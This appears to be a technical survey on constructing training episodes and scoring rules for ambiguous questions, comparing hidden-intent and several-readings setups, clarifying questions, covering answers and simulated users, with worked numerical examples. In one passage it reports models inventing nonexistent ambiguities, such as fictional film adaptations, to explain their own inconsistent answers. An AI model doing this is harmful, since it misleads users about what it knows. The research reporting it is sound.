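# One Hidden Intent or Several Valid Readings: Building Ambiguous Training Tasks for Language Models

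## Ambiguous requests and the two ways to build a training episode

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings that call for different answers or actions. Language models receive many such requests. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took questions that people had typed into Google and found more than one plausible answer for over half of them. Developers can build training episodes for handling ambiguity in two ways. They can fix one meaning as correct and hide it from the model, or accept several meanings as legitimate and score the response against all of them. The choice affects whether the model learns to guess, to ask, or to cover every meaning in one answer.

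Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give an example from the AmbigQA data: "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" The University of Louisville has a men's team and a women's team. The men won the national college tournament in 1980 and 1986. (They won again in 2013, but the NCAA, which runs the tournament, later vacated that title, so even the men's count has a fork in it.) The women lost the final in 2009 and 2013, and Louisville Athletics' *Louisville Women's Basketball Postseason History* shows no title for them through 2026. A model can respond in four ways:

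- A *direct answer* silently picks one meaning and answers it: "Two."
- A *covering answer* deals with two or more meanings in a single response: "The men's team has two, the women's team has none."
- A *stated assumption* answers one meaning and says which, so that the user can correct it: "Two, assuming you mean the men's team."
- A *clarifying question* tries to find out which meaning the user has in mind: "Do you mean the men's or the women's team?"

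Not every training system separates all four. Berant and colleagues tell their model to label a response as an "answer" if it gives only one interpretation, even if it ends by asking whether the user meant something else. The conversation ends after an answer, so nobody can correct a wrong assumption.

### Episodes, simulated users and scores

A *reading* is one possible meaning of an ambiguous request. An *episode* is one training interaction, from the user's request to the final scored response. If the model may ask questions during an episode, someone has to answer them. Human participants are expensive, so developers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and usually knows which reading that user intends.

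Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, built an early task with one hidden intent to evaluate models. They made 200 pairs of trivia questions by rewriting clear questions, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", as ambiguous ones, such as "Where in England was she born?" The model under test received the ambiguous version. A second language model had the original in its prompt and used it to answer clarifying questions.

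The *scoring rule* turns the end of an episode into a number, the reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, the scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes a simple variant in which the model generates conversations, the conversations are scored, the model is trained on the good ones, and the process repeats with the newly trained model. One problem is that a blind guess sometimes matches the right reading, and in that conversation it looks as good as a well-founded answer. The paper's remedy is to first find sequences of actions that reliably score well, then pick the best conversations that follow them.

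Preference training instead uses pairs of responses. A person or program marks one response as better, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. If the responses have scores, the higher-scoring one can be marked as better. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting preferences discourages models from asking questions. Annotators typically compare only candidates for the next reply, where a complete answer based on an assumption looks more useful than a question that only helps a turn later.

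For factual questions the score usually comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. *Exact match* gives 1 if the two strings agree, ignoring punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. This is harsh. If the reference is "Victor Hope" and the model writes "Lord Victor Hope", it gets nothing. Word overlap is gentler:

- *Precision* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, here 2/3.
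- *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, here 2/2.
- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.8, and it stays low if either one is low.

*SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, scores each answer by exact match and F1 against several reference answers and keeps the best score. This is harmless when the references are different phrasings of one answer, as they mostly are in SQuAD. But if the references reflect different readings of the question, the same formula gives full credit for matching any of them, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

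F1 can also be computed over whole answers. One AmbigQA question, "When does the new family guy season come out?", has three reference dates, one each for seasons 14, 15 and 16. A model that gives only the season 16 date has precision 1, recall 1/3 and F1 0.5. If it adds a wrong date, precision falls to 1/2 and F1 to 0.4.

### One hidden intent

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the clearest definition of the hidden-intent construction. The user sends a request *x*, which has a set of feasible outputs, Y = {y₁, …, yₖ}, one for each reading. The user wants one of these outputs, y\*, but the model is not told which. A probability distribution P(y = y\* | x) gives the chance that each output is the wanted one, based only on the words of the request. The model may ask a question, which the user answers in line with y\*. The scorer then compares the final output only with y\*.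 A *hidden-intent episode* is any episode whose builder has fixed one reading as correct and has not told the model which.

For the Louisville question, Y is {two, none}. If the simulated user follows the women's team, y\* is "none", and a model that answers "two" fails even though that answer is correct for the men's team.

The likelihood of each reading matters as much as the set of possible readings. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does, and a model that stopped to check would be a nuisance. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, think it may be better to answer directly when one reading dominates like this. The readings of "Who won the US Open?" are more evenly balanced. The published version of the paper uses this question to show a model answering "Novak Djokovic" to a user who meant the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won.

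Zhang and Choi concede that nobody can collect the true probabilities of the intents, which shift with time, place and person. They estimate them from Natural Questions, the older dataset that the AmbigQA questions come from. Its annotators had already written answers to the same search queries, and Zhang and Choi treat each answer as one draw from the distribution of intents. They also run a uniform version in which every reading counts equally.

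The same model scores very differently on the two versions. GPT-3, answering without clarification, was right 51.8% of the time on the sampled intents and 22.7% of the time on the uniform ones. Clarification added 10.0 points in the sampled version and 18.1 in the uniform one. These gains assume good questions, because another model that was given all the readings wrote the clarifying questions and answers. Drawing hidden intents uniformly, as Berant and colleagues do, therefore makes asking look more valuable than it would be with users who mostly mean the obvious thing. The sampled version doesn't fully match real use either, because the people who wrote the original answers hadn't typed the queries.

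### Several valid readings

In a *several-readings episode*, the scorer treats more than one reading of the request as legitimate. AmbigQA is the standard source of material. For each of its 14,042 questions, crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer, so that each version had only one answer. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, 4 November 2001 for the premiere at a London cinema and 16 November 2001 for the general release.

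The task is to produce the whole set of answers, and the score is F1 against the annotators' set. All answers in the set count equally. Stricter variants also compare the rewritten questions. Min and colleagues considered clarifying questions but decided against them because they prolong the user's search when a complete answer could end it at once.

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, thought a bare list of answers was not enough. Their example is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year because a revolution replaced one king with another, and a user who asks the question may well not know this. So they paired 6,316 ambiguous AmbigQA questions with paragraph-length answers, averaging about 65 words, that must contain every valid short answer and explain how the answers relate. Some AmbigQA questions have as many as 46 readings, but Stelmakh and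 colleagues dropped every question with more than six because they doubted that one coherent text could include them all. Their cutoff suggests roughly where covering answers stop being practical.

One ASQA score directly measures whether a response includes a question's short answers. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) explains that a response earns full marks only if it mentions all of them, and that a question has 3.4 short answers on average.

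The weakness of this construction is that its list of readings can be incomplete or wrong. When two AmbigQA workers annotated the same question independently, their answer sets matched with an F1 of only 60.8. Min and colleagues added a validation step for the development and test questions, but each training question had only one worker and no validation. If that worker missed a valid reading, a model loses points for finding it. Berant and colleagues also found implausible readings in some lists, and used another language model to filter the questions before training on them. Hidden-intent episodes built from the same lists are affected too, because a missing reading can never be the hidden intent and an implausible one sometimes will be.

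### The same question, built both ways

A developer can use an AmbigQA record for either construction. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) illustrates the ASQA data with the question "Who directed Scarface?", for which the annotators list Howard Hawks for the 1932 film and Brian de Palma for the 1983 one. The model does not see this list when it answers, and it would not see it in a hidden-intent episode either.

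| | Hidden-intent episode | Several-readings episode |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | "Who directed Scarface?" | "Who directed Scarface?" |
| The simulated user knows | that the 1983 film is meant | (no simulated user needed) |
| The scorer compares the response with | Brian de Palma | Howard Hawks and Brian de Palma |
| "Howard Hawks" earns | nothing | full or partial credit, depending on the scoring rule |

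Researchers have used the data both ways. ASQA keeps every reading of a question. Berant and colleagues pick one reading, give it to a simulated user and score only that one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) presents 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with its possible answers and a clarifying question, so that a system can ask which reading the user wants instead of answering them all. A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary.

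The two constructions differ in whether the builder picks one reading and hides it, and in which responses the scorer accepts. Hiding an intent does not by itself teach a model to ask. Zhang and Choi, for example, count a response as correct if the wanted answer appears anywhere in it, so a model can pass without asking by naming both directors, whichever film the user had in mind.

### A missing fact or an open choice

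Kuhn and colleagues describe a user who has a well-defined question in mind but accidentally sends a vaguer one. The user wants to know when Alan Bean landed on the moon and types "When did he land on the moon?" Only the user knows who "he" is, so even a model that knew everything about the Apollo programme would have to guess, ask, or list every astronaut who landed. A hidden intent models this situation faithfully, because there is one right answer and the model can't determine it from the request.

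A user who asks "How should I organize my desk?" could be happy with any of several answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a question is not ambiguous. It defines a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta belong to different Georgias, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct together. The paper identifies 206 questions in the AmbigQA data that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that do not meet this definition. Turning such a question into a hidden-intent episode would be a mistake, because the builder would pick one valid answer, such as "Italy", as the hidden target and mark another, such as "Rome", wrong.

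The definition doesn't separate all cases cleanly. Zhang and Choi sorted ambiguous questions by hand and put 44% of the question-answering cases under "multiple valid outputs". Their example is "When did west germany win the world cup?" West Germany won in 1954, 1974 and 1990. These answers are all true together, so they don't conflict by Lee and colleagues' criterion, and listing all three would serve nearly anyone. Zhang and Choi still treat the question as needing clarification ("Which time?"), because giving only one of several answers may mislead.

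The French question is harder to classify. Its two answers come from different parts of the same year, and a user who never knew about the revolution has no particular king in mind, so they couldn't answer "which ruler do you mean?" In a hidden-intent episode, the simulated user can always answer because the builder has put a reading in its prompt. The episode therefore makes the clarifying question look more useful than it would be to the person who typed the query.

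## One ambiguous question under five scoring rules

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the highest-scoring response depends on the scoring rule. A user asks, "What is the capital of Georgia?" With probability 0.6 they mean the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, and with probability 0.4 they mean the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. The model knows both answers. It may ask one question, which the user answers truthfully, but doing so incurs a *turn penalty* of 0.1. Including a second reading in the answer incurs a *length penalty* of 0.04. A fully correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

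The table gives the average reward for each response.

| Scoring rule | Direct answer ("Tbilisi") | Covering answer ("Tbilisi, Atlanta") | Clarifying question, then answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent, exact match of the whole response | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.90 | ask |
| Hidden intent, word-overlap F1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.90 | ask |
| Hidden intent, user picks out the relevant part | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.90 | cover |
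| Any-valid scoring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | answer directly |
| Coverage scoring of the final answer | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.40 | cover |

**Exact match.** "Tbilisi" matches the hidden answer in six episodes out of ten, so guessing it scores 0.6 on average. "Tbilisi, Atlanta" matches neither reference string and scores −0.04 because of the length penalty. A model that asks always learns the right reading and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so this rule trains the model to ask. If the builder doesn't allow questions, the rule trains the model to answer the more likely reading and never give both answers.

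These are averages, and in a single episode a lucky guess scores 1, which is more than asking can score. The model also has to ask sometimes before any reward can reinforce asking. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) found that six models given no special instructions asked a question or declined to answer on only 3% of AmbigQA questions.

**Word-overlap F1.** The covering answer now gets partial credit. One of its two words is right, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, or 0.63 after the length penalty. That is barely better than guessing, and guessing scores higher once the likelier reading has a probability above 0.63. This assumes a bare list of equally long answers with no words in common. A more helpful response, "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state", has six words after the scorer drops the articles, so its F1 is only 0.29. A model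 trained under this rule learns to ask if it can, and otherwise to hedge in as few words as possible.

**The user picks out the relevant part.** The simulated user submits for scoring only the part of the response that fits the hidden intent. Berant and colleagues train a model this way, with explicit penalties for turns and length. The covering answer always contains what the user wants, so it scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, which is higher than asking scores. Zhang and Choi accept any response that contains the wanted answer, which has the same effect.

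**Any-valid scoring.** This rule gives full credit for a correct answer to any legitimate reading. "Tbilisi" earns 1 whatever the user meant, and so does "Atlanta", which means that the rule doesn't even train the model to prefer the likelier reading. Covering and asking only add costs. (The 0.96 assumes that the scorer accepts a valid answer inside a longer response. With strict string matching the covering answer would fall to −0.04 again.)

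Baan and colleagues measured how much this leniency raises scores. They scored direct answers to AmbigQA questions against one randomly chosen reading, then against any reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 75.6%. Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, and the change in scoring doesn't affect the others, so the gap on the ambiguous ones was about 28 points.

**Coverage scoring.** The reward is the share of legitimate readings that the final answer addresses. "Tbilisi" covers one of two and scores 0.5, however likely that reading is. The covering answer scores 0.96. Asking scores lowest, because when the user replies "the state" and the model says "Atlanta", the reward still counts both capitals, which gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The model could ignore the reply and list both for 0.86, but then it had no reason to ask. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina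 and Lapata, 2025) uses this kind of reward on ambiguous requests and a precision reward on clear ones, so that the model doesn't invent readings.

### When to guess, cover or ask

Write *p* for the probability of the likeliest reading and *c* for the turn cost. Guessing earns *p* and asking earns 1 − *c*, so asking is better when

*c* < 1 − *p*.

A question is worth asking if the turn cost is lower than the chance that the guess is wrong. With a turn cost of 0.1, the model should ask when the most likely reading has a probability below 0.9. This threshold holds under all three hidden-intent rules but not under any-valid or coverage scoring, where no question can raise the reward.

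Covering several readings adds another threshold under the rule that lets the user pick out the relevant part. If each extra reading carries a length penalty *ℓ*, an answer covering *k* readings earns 1 − (*k* − 1)*ℓ*, which beats asking when (*k* − 1)*ℓ* < *c*. The rewards below assume equally likely readings and the penalties above.

| Number of readings | Guess | Cover all | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
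| 2 | 0.50 | **0.96** | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | **0.92** | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.88 | **0.90** |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.84 | **0.90** |

Covering scores highest when the question has two or three readings, and asking scores highest when it has four or more. If the model can't ask, covering beats guessing for up to 24 readings, even though nobody would want to read an answer that long. This happens because the penalty is the same 0.04 for every extra reading. A more realistic penalty per reading would probably increase as the list grows.

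When readings differ in probability, the best answer may leave some out, because adding a reading raises the score only if its probability exceeds its length penalty. Suppose four readings have probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.02. Covering all four scores 0.88, less than asking. Covering only the first two scores 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91, slightly more than asking. The decision to ask should therefore depend on how many readings are likely enough to mention, however many far-fetched ones there are.

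The table also assumes that one question is enough to identify the intended reading. If the model may ask only yes-or-no questions, it needs two to separate four readings, and covering all four again scores higher, at 0.88 against 0.80. Asking then starts to improve the score at six readings, where the best plan is to ask one question, which halves the list, and cover the remaining three in the answer. This scores 0.82, against 0.80 for listing all six.

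People seem to make a similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The customer might want a cocktail or a soft drink, and the bar had either two or four of each. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer was after. When the customer's preference was uncertain, more participants listed everything if the menu was short, and more asked if it was long. The paper's mathematical model uses almost the same payoffs as those here, with 1 or 0 for a partial answer and 1 minus a penalty for the full list.

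### Adding the stated assumption

The first table has no column for answers that state an assumption, because all five rules end the episode at the first answer. "Tbilisi, assuming you mean the country" is wrong for everyone who meant the state, and those users get no chance to object. Under every rule, it scores no higher than the bare guess, and under exact match the extra words reduce its score to 0. A model trained in such episodes gains nothing by stating its assumption, even if doing so would help a real user.

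Now let the episode continue, so that a user who sees a wrong assumption corrects it and the model answers again. Write *r* for the *correction cost*, the reward lost when this happens. The stated assumption earns

1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*,

that is, 1 minus the chance of being wrong times the cost of correction. It beats asking when that product is below the turn cost. The reason is that a question costs every user a turn, while a wrong assumption costs only the users who meant something else.

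With a correction penalty of 0.2, the stated assumption scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, just above the 0.90 for asking. With a penalty of 1, it scores 0.60, the same as a silent guess, because the correction comes too late to help, as when the model has already sent a message to the wrong person. The stated assumption and asking score the same when the correction penalty is 0.25, two and a half times the penalty for a question. Covering both readings scores 0.96, which beats asking and the stated assumption at either penalty, so the stated assumption is most useful where a second answer would be long, or where the model has to act and can't do both.

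A shopping task in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) uses the kind of correction with the smaller penalty. According to its prompt, every question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a refused purchase uses up twice as much, so *r* = 2*c*. The value of *c* then cancels out when comparing asking with showing a product, and the model should show a product whenever it is more than half sure. The prompt also says that the shopper gives reasons for rejecting a product, so a wrong attempt gives the model some of the information a question would. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the episode also continues after a proposal. A simulated user checks the proposed solution against a fixed set of preferences and supplies a correction if it fails.

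Findings suggest that correcting a misreading burdens the user with more than one extra turn. In an example from *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), a user explains after the first draft that the document is for an engineering postmortem and has to say why a rollout failed. The assistant adds root causes to the existing draft instead of starting again, and traces of the first reading remain, so the user still has only a partly corrected document after the extra turn.

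The other problem is that users may not correct the assumption at all. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) analysed conversations between 16 people and a spoken system that guided them through a virtual city. The system sometimes repeated in passing what it had understood ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"). When it had misheard, users did not correct the mistake 82% of the time. If that rate applied to the Georgia example, with uncorrected mistakes scoring 0, the stated assumption would score 0.66 instead of 0.92. It scores higher than asking only if users fail to correct fewer than about 6% of wrong assumptions.

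Skantze's figure probably overstates the problem for written answers. He suspected that people didn't realize they should correct the fragments because the system's intonation was flat and such fragments were new to them. A written sentence beginning "assuming you mean" is harder to miss. Asking was unreliable too, since users did not confirm a third of the questions in which the system had understood them correctly. Still, if a simulated user catches every wrong assumption, stating an assumption will look more effective than it is.

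### The value of information

All these comparisons are cases of one formula from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Let *b*(*θ*) be the probability the model gives to each possible intent *θ*, and let *U*(*θ*, *a*) be the worth of response *a* if *θ* is what the user wants. The value of responding now is that of the best available response:

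*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*).

A question *q* may bring various replies *y*, and each would change the probabilities to some new *b_y*. The value of information is the average value after the reply minus the value now:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*).

The value of a clarifying question is the score of the best response after the user's reply minus the score of the best immediate response. The model should ask if this value exceeds the penalty for an extra turn. Under exact match, the two scores are 1 and 0.6, so asking is worth 0.4. Under the F1 rule, it is worth 0.37. Where the user picks out the relevant part of the response, it is worth only 0.04, because an answer that covers several readings already scores 0.96. Under any-valid and coverage scoring, it is worth nothing. The user's request is equally ambiguous in all five cases, so a measure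 of ambiguity alone can't determine whether a model should ask.

The formula also rules out questions that would give the model information without improving its answer. Suppose a reply would move the probability of the country from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal chances. "Tbilisi" would remain a best guess in both cases, so the question would have zero value. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction, using planning problems for which a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact can change the best decision. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, where they train a model to ask about images.

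*U* reflects the stakes. If the difference between a right and a wrong response is *L* instead of 1, asking beats guessing when *c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*. With *L* = 10 and *c* still at 0.1, the model should keep asking until it is 99% sure. Dong and colleagues test this with an animal guessing game, where a right answer is worth 1, and a medical diagnosis guessing game, where it is worth 10. In the medical game, their method kept asking for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

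Software designers worked with these ideas long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz plotted each option's expected utility as a straight line against that probability. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. With the numbers from the Georgia example, the upper threshold is again 0.9.

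Several of Horvitz's twelve principles correspond to parts of this calculation. Programs should account for their uncertainty about the user's goals, use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter while taking into account the bother to the user, and limit the harm from wrong guesses. When uncertain, they should also do less, but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick the day, which is close to a covering answer. The thresholds also depend on circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, so the program should then require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it.

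OpenAI gave its models similar advice in words. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a rule from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under that rule, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. OpenAI suggested that models state an assumption instead of asking a trivial question, and it warned about actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction.

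### Where the model breaks

The example assumes that the model knows both capitals. Suppose instead that it knows the answer to either reading only with probability *s*. Guessing then scores *s* × *p* and asking scores *s* − *c*, so asking is better only if *c* < *s*(1 − *p*). With the numbers above, a model that knows fewer than a quarter of the answers should not ask, because it would usually answer wrongly even after the user clarified the question.

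Clarifying a question helps only if the model can then answer it, and on AmbigQA models often answer from memory. Baan and colleagues gave each model the annotators' clarified version of the question, which is as good as a perfect clarifying exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Berant and colleagues found that making their untrained model always ask raised its F1 from 14.3 to 16.3 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and from 52.3 to 62.7 on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that the model is given. A builder who wants to teach a model to ask should therefore supply the facts it needs to answer, or wrong answers will cancel most of the reward for a good question.

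A model's ignorance can also look like ambiguity. Baan and colleagues let models inspect ten of their own answers before deciding what to do. When the answers disagreed because a model was making things up, it sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain the disagreement. For example, it asked the user which of several nonexistent film adaptations they meant.

The model's probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose it gives the country a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. It will guess and score 0.6 on average, when asking would have scored 0.9. If it instead gives 0.6 when the true figure is 0.95, it will ask needlessly and lose only 0.05. Models seem prone to overconfidence, the more harmful of these two mistakes. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences 50 times each and counted the readings.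 After instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, most models strongly favoured a single reading, whereas the raw models had preserved more of the uncertainty.

A builder also can't easily get the right probabilities from a model's confidence. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 confidence measures on five models, using a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of good and bad responses and 0 means no better than chance. On clear questions, the highest score was 0.64. When they mixed in questions with key details removed, every measure scored lower, and the highest score was 0.45.

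Results from Dong and colleagues, who ask the model to state its probabilities, fit this. In the combined guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per turn, against 3.65 for the best hand-tuned alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 per turn, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With correct probabilities, the formula should not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

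Finally, the user may not have decided what they want, in which case there is no hidden intent for the probabilities to describe. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who recognize a preference only after the model raises it or shows them an example. They prompted two models to help these users work out what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mainly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score for uncovering preferences on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

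## Several simulated users behind one question

In an episode with one hidden intent, only one simulated user answers the clarifying question, and that user may want what the model would have guessed anyway. Zhang and colleagues put the same question to several simulated users, one for each answer that annotators found. They score each conversation, average the scores, and use the averages to decide which responses the model should learn to prefer. They suspected that ordinary preference data is biased against asking clarifying questions, and they wanted to correct that bias.

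### From a request to a preference

A poster by Zhang and colleagues uses the example of three users who ask, "Who is the highest paid football player?" Two mean soccer and expect Cristiano Ronaldo, and one means American football and expects Joe Burrow. The table shows which users get the answer they wanted.

| Response | First soccer fan | Second soccer fan | American football fan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
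| A: "Cristiano Ronaldo" | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| B: "Joe Burrow" | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| C: asks which sport | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| D: asks which time period | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |

In training, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions, and a second model supplies one direct answer.
2. For each question and each user, a simulator reads the request, the question and the answer that this user expects, and writes the user's reply.
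3. A third model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer. With *k* users, one clarifying question leads to *k* final answers.
4. A program compares each final answer *ŷᵢ* with the answer *yᵢ* that user *i* expects, using exact match (EM).
5. The clarifying question's score is the average, (1/*k*) Σ EM(*ŷᵢ*, *yᵢ*). A direct answer gets its score from the same formula, except that every user receives the same *ŷ*.
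6. The responses form pairs for preference training, and the higher-scoring one in each pair counts as better. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Response D shows why the tie rule is needed. All three users reply "Currently", which doesn't identify the sport, so the model defaults to Ronaldo and scores 2/3, the same as response A. The rule ranks D below A's direct answer because D's question adds a turn for every user without helping any of them.

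Asking carries no other penalty. In the terms of the previous section, the penalty for an extra turn is large enough to break a tie but too small to outweigh a single user. If a request had ten readings and a question served two users while the direct answer served one, the question would win, even though all ten users would have to reply.

### One intent per user, all readings in the score

Each conversation on its own is a hidden-intent episode. But the preference depends on how many of the annotated answers a response reaches, and every annotated answer counts as legitimate, as in a several-readings episode.

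Under the coverage scoring described earlier, asking which Georgia the user meant scored badly because the final answer named only one capital. Here the scorer combines the answers from separate conversations. The user who meant the country gets Tbilisi and the user who meant the state gets Atlanta, so the clarifying question earns full marks.

Averaging also removes the luck of which user is drawn. Suppose the builder drew one football fan at random for each comparison between A and C. Two times out of three it would be a soccer fan, both responses would score 1, and the tie rule would favour the guess. Most of the pairs would then train the model not to ask, even though asking serves more people. Averaging over all three users first makes C win by 1 to 2/3 every time. Averaging before comparing matters because a preference pair records only which response won. It would matter less with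 a numerical reward, because the large loss in the third case would still show up in the average.

The poster has two soccer fans, so the more common reading counts for more. In the data, Zhang and colleagues simulate one user per distinct answer, so each reading counts once, however rare it is. When a question has *k* readings, a direct answer can therefore satisfy at most one user in *k*. The ambiguous test questions have 3.7 answers on average. Weighting the readings equally, like any uniform draw of intents, makes guessing look worse than it would be with real users.

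The candidates do not include a covering answer, such as "Ronaldo in soccer, Burrow in American football." This answer would satisfy all three users in one turn, so a rule that prefers fewer turns would have to rank it above question C. The scorer would also have to change, since the sentence is not an exact match for either name. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap, suggest that giving several answers may be better when there are only a few readings, and leave this to future work. Their preferences can therefore show that asking is better than guessing silently, but not whether it is better than a covering answer, which some systems in later sections allow.

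The evaluation includes a rough substitute. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers from a model that answers directly and submitted the *k* most frequent, with *k* set to the true number of answers. With Llama 3, this scored an F1 of 20.2 on ambiguous questions, compared with 19.2 for giving a single answer and 31.7 for asking a clarifying question. But the model had learned to give one answer at a time, and its guesses vary when it doesn't know the answer as well as when the question is ambiguous. A model trained to list the readings might do much better.

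### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They avoided the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained on the questions in Natural Questions. The models first learned to ask clarifying questions from 8,000 examples written by GPT-4, then went through preference training. For each example, GPT-4 received a request with several possible answers and wrote a question to tell them apart.

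The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 788 with a single annotated answer and 1,172 with several. The score is F1 over the set of answers, and a system that asks gets credit only if each answer reaches the right user. These are the results for Llama 3:

| System | Model turns | F1, single-answer questions | F1, ambiguous questions | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
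| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained on ordinary preferences | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained with simulated users | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses, trained with simulated users | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison, because both systems trained on the same candidate questions and only the ranking differed. In the third row, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences about single replies ranked the questions, and Llama 3 ended up slightly worse than before. In the fourth, ranking the questions by what happened after the users replied added 5 points. The gap between the two rankings was 4.5 points for Llama 2 and 4.4 for Gemma, which supports the suspicion that a clarifying question is hard to judge before someone has answered it.

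Learning when to ask went less well. The system in the last row asks on 57% of questions and scores 29.1, while randomly sending 57% of questions to the always-asking system and the rest to the directly answering one would score about 31.5. The decisions about when to ask were slightly better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama 2's decisions with random ones at the same ask rate, F1 fell from 24.3 to 23.4. The more likely explanation for the low score is that a model trained to do both jobs asks worse questions or gives worse answers than a model trained for only one.

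Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched AmbigQA's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random decisions. Asking every time would have scored 59.8%, because that share of the test questions is ambiguous. A separate classifier trained on the labels reached 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask gave an F1 of 23.9, no better than the 24.3 from Llama 2's own decisions.

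Zhang and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, which counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question has one answer and the model gets it right. On this measure, Llama 2 scored 61.9%, random decisions 55.4% and the classifier 57.7%. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give a reason to take this measure seriously. They distinguish the readings a question has from those a particular model can answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a small model may be able to give only Holloway. Even if this model asks which film the user means, it can satisfy only the user who meant the 1967 one. Asking therefore scores the same as answering directly, and the method breaks ties in favour of answering, so it trains this model not to ask about a question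 that annotators correctly call ambiguous. That saves a turn, but the user who wanted Johansson gets Holloway without any warning.

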